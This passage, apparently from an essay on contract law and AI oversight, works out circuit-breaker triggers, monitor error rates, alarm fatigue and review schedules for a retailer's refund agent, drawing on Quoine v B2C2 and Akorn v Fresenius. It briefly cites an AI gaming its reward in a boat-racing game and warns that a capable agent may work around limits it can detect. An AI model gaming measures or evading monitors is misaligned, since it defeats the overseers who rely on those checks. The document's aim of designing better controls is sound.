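Some of these stopping rules would suit the refund agent better than others. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, three independent false alarms in a row would occur about once in 16 million attempts, so three consecutive refusals are good evidence that something is wrong, though the fault could be in the detector if it keeps misreading the same harmless task. A limit of 20 total refusals works for a coding session, which ends, but the refund agent would reach it through false alarms alone about every 72 minutes. OpenAI's rolling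 window of 50 reviews suits an agent that runs continuously.

The error rates may transfer less well than the rules. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark ranked sessions from another better than chance. An AI monitor trained on neither benchmark did well on the second, but at an attack rate of 2 per cent, most of its alarms would still have been false. The supplier should measure its detector's error rates on the retailer's own refunds before the parties agree on any threshold.

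### Alarm fatigue

If a clerk spends a minute on each of the 502 daily alarms, the work takes more than eight hours and uncovers about two prejudicial actions. Almost anyone would start clicking "harmless" without looking. Axelsson, drawing on research in power stations and other industrial plants, suggests that most operators stop trusting an alarm even before half of its warnings are false.

For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them approve or reject a coding agent's actions. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

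The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than a clerk protecting her employer's money. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison. Still, the gap is large. If the retailer's clerk caught 13.6 per cent of the real alarms, she and the detector together would stop about 13 per cent of prejudicial actions, even though the detector flags 95 per cent of them.

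Too many interruptions also lead people to switch the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users had let their agent run every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. A customer-service manager who has had five false trips in a month may likewise ask the supplier to double the limit. Any change to a threshold should need the finance manager's written approval.

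*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a better remedy, which is to set a maximum review load for each person. If the load exceeds that maximum, the business must slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The paper also recommends slipping known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. The retailer could add ten deliberately incorrect refunds a week, with payment disabled, and would soon know whether its clerk was still checking carefully.

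A business can also send people fewer alarms. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* sorted its findings by severity, sent 243 to human investigators and left 10,210 to automated monitoring, which cut the investigators' work by a factor of 43. Naagarajan and Streif suggest using a monitor to rank runs for review. If the refund clerk can examine 60 alarms properly in a day, she should get the 60 with the largest expected losses (the probability of harm multiplied by the amount at stake). Some harm will be among the other 442, but she would probably have missed it if she had tried to review all 502.

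### Who sets the number

The supplier and the retailer will often want different thresholds because the result of the stopping rule depends on who pays. For the £500,000 stock order, the retailer's threshold is 4 per cent if it bears both the loss and the cost of the outage. A supplier that bears none of the loss but gives up £1,000 a day in fees during an outage has no reason to suspend the system, however likely the loss is.

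Making the supplier liable for missed harm can lead it to suspend the agent too readily. Suppose it must compensate the retailer up to a year's fees of £360,000. It now risks £360,000 by letting the agent run and £1,000 by stopping it, so its threshold is below 0.3 per cent. A single alarm would be enough to trigger a suspension, and the retailer would bear the £20,000 cost of each outage. If the supplier also has to pay £20,000 a day for a wrongful suspension, its threshold rises to 5.8 per cent, close to the retailer's original figure.

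Compensation also changes the retailer's incentives. If the retailer can recover £360,000 of a £500,000 loss, it risks only £140,000 of its own money and would prefer to keep the agent running until the probability of harm reached 14 per cent. The parties should therefore calculate the threshold from the total loss and the total cost, regardless of who pays, and write it into the contract.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lets the deployer, here the retailer, choose the threshold based on its circumstances and tolerance for risk. That's sensible, since the retailer knows what an outage or a bad order would cost. But the supplier usually knows more about the detector and has commercial reasons to make it raise fewer alarms. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that common product measures, such as the share of tasks an agent completes, make an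 agent look worse whenever it pauses, even for a good reason.

A threshold in the contract offers little protection if the supplier can freely adjust the scores compared with it. A supplier could meet a promise of fewer than ten false alarms a day by making the detector less sensitive, and the retailer might not discover the extra missed harm for months. The contract should specify a maximum false-positive rate and a minimum detection rate, and let the retailer test both with staged faults that the supplier hasn't seen.

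## Why triggers cannot be fully specified in advance

Even a well-chosen threshold helps only with harm that somebody thought to measure. Schedule 1 of the refund agent's contract has no condition about what the agent tells shoppers. Suppose a thief finds an order number on a discarded parcel and opens three chats. He asks which phone number the courier will ring, where the parcel went and which card will receive the refund. The agent answers each question as it would for the real shopper, and the three answers together may let the thief impersonate her to her bank. No money leaves the retailer, so none of the limits applies.

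The parties could add a condition about personal details, but they would probably never finish adding conditions. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Nobody can list all the harmful acts open to an agent that can do many different things.
2. The quantities that software can measure differ from the harm they stand for.
3. The agent, its tasks and the business change after the parties sign.
4. Any fixed list of triggers therefore misses some harm.

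The defensible conclusion is that no fixed list of triggers can catch all the harm and still let the agent do useful work. Without the second condition, the conclusion would be false, because a breaker that trips on every action misses nothing, though it also leaves the retailer without an agent.

### Listing the harmful acts

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each side owes or receives for every action in every possible state of the world. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) start from the long-standing view that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. They give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, but the agreement states neither exception. They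 argue that the goals designers give to AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts do. Most of those reasons also apply to Schedule 1.

| Reason for a gap | Example for the refund agent | Would more work before signing close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | The thief's three chats | Sometimes |
| Covering it costs too much | Refunds to shoppers who have died | Yes, at a price |
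| Nobody can prove it happened | A curt reply that loses a customer | No |
| The parties expect to know more later | Limits for the agent's first Christmas | No, they need the data |
| The parties leave it to a third party | The meaning of "serious harm" | Partly |
| One side keeps quiet | The supplier knows that the agent misreads claims written in Welsh | Only if the supplier has to disclose it |

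Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that the last reason carries over easily to AI, since a designer doesn't bargain with a machine. But it does apply to Schedule 1, because two companies negotiate it and a supplier that volunteers its agent's weaknesses may lose the sale.

There are also too many possible sequences of actions to review in advance. If the refund agent had only 12 kinds of action, it could combine them into 12⁵, or 248,832, different sequences of five. A lawyer who spent one minute on each would need more than two years of full-time work, even without considering amounts, shoppers and dates.

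However, a trigger can specify a harmful effect without naming the act that causes it. The £15,000 hourly limit stops a burst of refunds whether the cause is a misread policy, a thief or a software fault that nobody has imagined. A list of effects is much shorter than a list of acts, and the refund agent has few kinds of effect: it pays money, orders goods and gives out information. The premise is therefore fairly weak for this agent, but it is much stronger for a general-purpose assistant that can also sign contracts, write software and hire contractors, because its effects can be as varied as an employee's.

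Employers cope with gaps in employment contracts because workers fill them in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but if one stands in her way, she walks round it because she knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. A general instruction to disturb as little as possible wouldn't fix this, since nobody cares about the vase if the boxes hold equipment a hospital urgently needs.

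A trigger can respond only to conditions specified in advance. A court may later decide that a supplier had an unwritten duty to protect shoppers' addresses, but that ruling comes too late to trip a circuit breaker when the breach occurs.

### Stand-ins for harm

OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to score well by circling the targets without ever finishing the race. People respond to measures in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists' examples of teachers who drill pupils for tests at the expense of creative problem-solving, and of car mechanics who are paid per completed repair and mislead customers about what needs fixing.

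The refund agent's schedule has a similar weakness. Under one condition, a clerk checks the agent's refusals if it refuses at least twice its usual share of claims. Suppose the agent normally refuses 100 claims a day, and an update makes it ask everyone with a doubtful claim for another photograph instead. It now leaves 300 claims waiting for photographs that few shoppers will send. More people go without their money, but this doesn't trigger the check because the share of refusals has fallen to zero.

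Economists sometimes recommend weakening or dropping the reward for an easily measured task so that people don't neglect their other tasks. The retailer should therefore be careful about paying the supplier a bonus for each month in which the breaker doesn't trip. The supplier could earn the bonus by repairing faults, but also by persuading the retailer to raise the limits. A capable agent may also work around any limit it can detect or infer.

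Some measures track the harm much more closely than others. The hourly limit measures the money paid out directly, so it may trip when every refund is correct, but a fast loss will always trip it. A count of refusals is a poor measure of whether shoppers are getting what the law requires. The premise that triggers cannot be fully specified in advance is therefore strong for legal and reputational harm but weak for large, sudden losses of money.

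### Changes after signature

Suppose a manager lets the agent offer gift cards to shoppers who prefer them to refunds. The limits in Schedule 1 count only refunds, so the agent could give away any number of £40 gift cards without reaching a limit. The schedule covered the agent's payments last week but no longer does, even though nobody has changed the software or broken the contract.

Ordinary growth causes the opposite error. The agent pays about £3,300 an hour in refunds on average. If refunds grow by 3 per cent a month, the average will reach about £6,800 after two years, and every busy hour will pass the £7,500 limit at which the gate slows the agent down. The trigger based on the £40 average refund has the same problem, because if prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the average refund will be 10 per cent above £40 in a little over three years, although nothing is wrong.

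The parties can solve part of this by setting refund limits as a percentage of the retailer's sales. If the limits were based on the agent's own recent refunds, a slow fault would raise the limits along with the refunds. Gift cards need a different solution because a refund limit doesn't count them, however it is calculated.

Sometimes the agent changes so slowly that no particular day marks the breach. Suppose the retailer's policy allows refunds for faulty shoes. In January the agent pays for split soles, by March it also pays for loose stitching, and by June it pays for scuffed toes. A clerk who compares one week's decisions with the previous week's sees almost no difference. Olga Mack, who runs a contract-software company, argues in Above the Law that this kind of change makes it hard to answer basic contractual questions, such as when something changed and when one party should have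 told the other. If the over-generous refunds cost £500 a day, and the retailer dates the breach to 1 March while the supplier dates it to 1 June, they disagree about £46,000 of refunds.

Mack reports that in 2025 some commercial contracts began to include triggers for escalation and notices tied to what a system does. She gives no count and sells tools for analysing contracts, so this is at most an early sign of a trend.

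The retailer can set a fixed baseline by having clerks decide 100 sample refund claims before the agent starts. The supplier then runs the agent on the same claims every month. The contract could define a breach as the agent granting ten more refunds than the clerks did. Ten is arbitrary, but it gives both sides a definite date for the breach. The test won't reveal mistakes about products that the retailer starts selling later.

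### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is fixed before people act ("refunds in any 60 minutes reach £15,000"), from standards, whose content a judge or other decision-maker supplies afterwards ("seriously undermines the purpose"). Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for those who judge them later.

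The better choice therefore depends partly on how often a situation will arise. Suppose a rule costs £3,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time and almost nothing to apply, while a standard costs £200 to write and £50 of a manager's time whenever somebody applies it. The rule is cheaper if the situation arises more than (3,000 − 200) / 50 = 56 times. The retailer handles 2,000 refunds a day, so it should have rules for ordinary refunds, but it shouldn't spend £3,000 on a rule for a warehouse flood, which is unlikely to happen that often.

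Besides differing from a standard in cost, a rule can be overinclusive, covering harmless conduct, or underinclusive, leaving out harmful conduct. In a breaker, these faults cause false trips and missed trips. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from whether it is a rule or a standard. The recall limit in Schedule 1 adds detail that makes a crude rule fit better, but the result is still a rule that somebody had to think of beforehand.

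A standard such as "serious harm" can cover a danger that nobody foresaw, but someone has to judge whether it has been met before the breaker can trip. An AI monitor could now do this by reading each session, which would make standards much less work to apply. The parties would then depend on the monitor's judgement. It would sometimes raise false alarms or miss serious harm, and the parties couldn't list its mistakes in advance, just as they can't list the agent's.

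### The blank schedule

The Society for Computers and Law's pro-customer breaker clause refers to a schedule of circumstances for stopping the system, but it gives the schedule no number and suggests no contents. This is understandable because the clause is meant for many kinds of AI system, and a list that works for a refund agent would be useless for software that reads X-rays.

The society's notes on the customer's requirements recommend measurable benchmarks, with general obligations as extra protection, and suggest a process for changing the requirements. They also warn that an AI system needs monitoring and testing throughout its use. A retailer that follows this advice must still decide which events should stop its agent.

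In *More model contractual AI clauses*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the society's clauses for referring mostly to detailed schedules, with no default proposal, or to industry standards. He objects most to the term "Good Industry Practice", which qualifies the supplier's duties on matters such as security and discrimination but which the parties have to define themselves. He warns that a supplier with more bargaining power could accept wording that favours the customer and then weaken it through the definition.

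The breaker clause doesn't use that term, but its blank schedule allows the same tactic. A supplier could agree to the clause and then list a single circumstance, such as a fire at its data centre. The customer could still order a stop under the clause, but it would have to notice every other problem itself.

Sanchez-Graells, who is mainly concerned with public buyers, wants clear and binding outside standards that contracts can refer to. These would help with common dangers, for example by requiring every agent that makes payments to have an hourly limit. But the drafters of a standard couldn't set the right limit for each business or foresee a recall of lamps, so the retailer would still have to write part of the schedule.

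### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a loss that arose although the programs on both sides of the trades had worked as designed. Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies. By its own estimate, it also accounted for about 98 per cent of the exchange's market-making trades, which come from standing offers that keep a market active. It placed these offers through a program that took prices from other exchanges. B2C2, another market-maker, used its own program. The loss developed in five steps:

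1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its trading program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to exchange ether for bitcoin.
2. Over the next six days, the existing orders gradually ran out.
3. On 19 April, so few orders remained that Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The software automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available.
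4. B2C2's program needed a price to work from even in an empty market, so its programmer had given it a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The program now offered ether at about that price.
5. Quoine's software accepted the offers in 13 trades, at about 250 times the market rate of 0.04 bitcoin.

The two customers owed about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

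Quoine relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website a month earlier, which warned that the system might produce an "aberrant value" for a price and that Quoine might cancel a transaction based on one. The court held that the statement was never a term of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without alerting users to any change. Even if it had been a term, it would have covered only prices that differed from what the user intended because of a system failure or emergency maintenance. B2C2's program had quoted the price it was designed to quote, and Quoine's software had bought at the best price, as designed. The court refused to read the statement as letting Quoine check other people's trades for "reasonableness" and cancel those that failed.

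Quoine also asked the court to imply a term allowing it to reverse trades at abnormal prices after a technical failure. Under Singapore law, a court can imply a term only where the parties left a gap because they hadn't considered the issue. Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible, so the contract had no such gap.

Its last main argument was that the two customers had been mistaken about the price. B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, so the court looked at what its programmer had known. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, his knowledge mattered from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. The trial judge had found that he never considered such trades a real possibility, and the mistake argument failed. This reasoning may not apply as easily to an AI agent,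 because its programmers often can't predict its output.

Four of the five judges held Quoine liable for breach of contract, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. However, the court overturned a separate finding of breach of trust.

The risk statement dealt with a miscalculated price, but the loss came from correctly calculated prices in an almost empty market. This is good evidence that people fail to foresee how harm will come about, but weaker evidence that they can't write a trigger for it. A rule that suspended trading when a price reached ten times its level an hour earlier would have caught these trades without its drafter having to predict forgotten passwords or fallback prices. Quoine's customers could also have accepted such a rule more easily than a power to undo trades afterwards, since a pause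 takes nothing from a trader who has already been paid.

### Akorn v Fresenius

Companies that buy other companies have long relied on a broad standard for events they can't list. Months may pass between signing a merger agreement and completing it, so the buyer often reserves the right to withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse effect". The usual definition is any material, adverse effect that doesn't fall within a stated exception. Goodwin (2018) describes this definition as broad and somewhat circular, and courts have to work out what it means.

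In *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018), the Delaware Court of Chancery let Fresenius, a German healthcare company, withdraw from its agreement to buy the American drug maker Akorn. Fresenius had agreed in April 2017 to pay $34 a share. Akorn's results fell sharply in the next quarter, and Akorn blamed unexpected competition and the loss of an important contract. Anonymous letters then led Fresenius to investigate Akorn's data handling, where it found serious and widespread problems. Fresenius terminated the agreement in April 2018, and Akorn sued to force the sale.

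The court ruled for Fresenius on three grounds. Akorn's statements about its regulatory compliance were so inaccurate that a material adverse effect could reasonably be expected. Akorn had also failed to run its business in the ordinary way after signing, and the decline of that business was itself a material adverse effect. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in December 2018 (*Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*).

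The decline mattered because it was specific to Akorn and because it lasted. Buyers in earlier cases, by contrast, had tried to escape their deals because of industry-wide trends. Kilpatrick Townsend's *DE Chancery Court Finds Material Adverse Effect* (2018) explains that the decision reinforced an existing test that the effect must be "durationally significant".

The comparison with the rest of the industry would work well for the refund agent. If every retailer's refunds double after Christmas, the agent is probably not at fault. Requiring lasting harm would not work, because the breaker would then act too late. Withdrawing from a merger ends it permanently, which justifies a heavy burden of proof, but the retailer can reverse a suspension the same afternoon and so needs much less evidence to impose one.

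The case also shows how much work it can take to apply a standard. The five-day trial followed eleven weeks of hurried preparation and involved 1,892 exhibits and 54 depositions. The opinion runs to 246 pages, yet the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend thought it gave only limited new guidance on when a material adverse effect exists. Fresenius's managers suspected one by September 2017, but their lawyers weren't sure they could prove it. They had reason to hesitate, because no Delaware court had yet found one between signing and closing (Weinstein, Epstein and Soran, 2018, *Drafting Considerations from the MAC Decision*).

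The court ruled 162 days after Fresenius terminated the agreement. If the refund agent stayed off that long while a court decided whether the harm was "serious", the retailer would lose £3.24 million. The contract therefore needs to name a person who can apply the standard at once, and to include terms that let the agent restart while the dispute continues.

### Narrowing the gap

A business can avoid much of the difficulty of listing forbidden acts by listing permitted ones and having software block everything else. This suits the refund agent, whose job is narrow, but it doesn't prevent harm from permitted acts, and it blocks useful acts that nobody listed. If 0.5 per cent of the agent's 100,000 daily actions were useful but unlisted, clerks would have to review 500 requests a day, which would take more than eight hours at a minute each. For a general-purpose assistant, the list would have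 to include nearly everything the business wants done.

A broad standard backed by a person's judgement covers more situations than a list of specific triggers, provided that the person is available and informed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economic result that somebody must have authority to decide what a contract leaves open, and that this authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect joint profit more. The retailer knows about its sales, recalls and policies, so it should decide when to stop the agent, while the supplier's engineers should decide how to repair it. Economists also distinguish the right to decide from the practical capacity to do so, and a manager who can stop the agent but can't read its logs has only the right. The main cost is staff. Paying somebody £20 an hour to be on duty around the clock all year comes to about £175,000,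 so the retailer would probably add the task to an existing night manager's job and accept slower decisions.

Scheduled reviews deal with change, but gaps stay open between them. If new gaps appear at a rate of λ a day, each costs the business *g* pounds a day until the next review, and a review costs *K* pounds, then reviewing every *T* days leaves a gap open for *T*/2 days on average. The total daily cost is *K*/*T* + λ*gT*/2, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*K*/(λ*g*)). With two new gaps a year, losses of £600 a day from each and a review cost of £4,000, the best interval is about 49 days. The formula assumes that every review finds every gap, which is optimistic. The parties should also hold a review whenever the agent gets a new task, because that is when gaps like the gift card one open.

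Renegotiation gives each side a chance to hold out, because the old contract sets the terms on which they bargain over the new one. If an outdated limit stays in force until both sides agree to change it, the side that benefits from it can wait. The two sides can pay an independent expert to break the deadlock.

A cautious default holds any unfamiliar case and sends it to a clerk. The retailer has to define "unfamiliar" as something software can measure, which brings back the problem of stand-ins. Suppose the gate holds a refund unless the agent has already handled 50 with the same product type, 50 with the same payment method and 50 from the same country. With 40 product types, five payment methods and six countries, clerks would check at most 2,550 refunds, which would take about 43 hours at one minute each. Treating every combination as a separate category would create 1,200 categories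 and up to 60,000 checks, or 1,000 hours of work. Counting each feature separately is practical but misses unusual combinations of familiar features. Neither version would detect the slow change in refunds for shoes, because the agent has already handled many of them.

The schedule below combines the four remedies for the refund agent. To apply the schedule's first paragraph, the supplier would have to route the agent's messages, as well as its refunds and orders, through the gate.

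**Schedule 5: Acts and situations not covered by Schedule 1**

1. **Permitted acts.** The Agent may look up orders, pay refunds, order stock, write to listed wholesalers about orders and tell shoppers how their claims are progressing. The gate shall block any other act, and any message to a shopper that contains an address, phone number or card details.
2. **Unfamiliar cases.** The gate shall hold a refund until the Agent has handled [50] involving the same type of product, [50] with the same payment method and [50] from the same country. A clerk decides each refund that the gate holds.
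3. **Judgement.** The Supplier shall give the Customer's [duty manager] live access to the Agent's logs, so that she can decide whether to use the Customer's right to suspend the Agent.
4. **Revision.** The parties shall review Schedules 1 and 5 every [seven] weeks, after each suspension and before the Agent takes on a new task. If they cannot agree on a change within [14] days, an independent expert shall decide, and the more cautious proposal applies until then.

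The ban on personal details would have stopped the thief with the discarded parcel. It would also keep the agent from helping a shopper check whether she typed her address correctly, so she would have to call a clerk.
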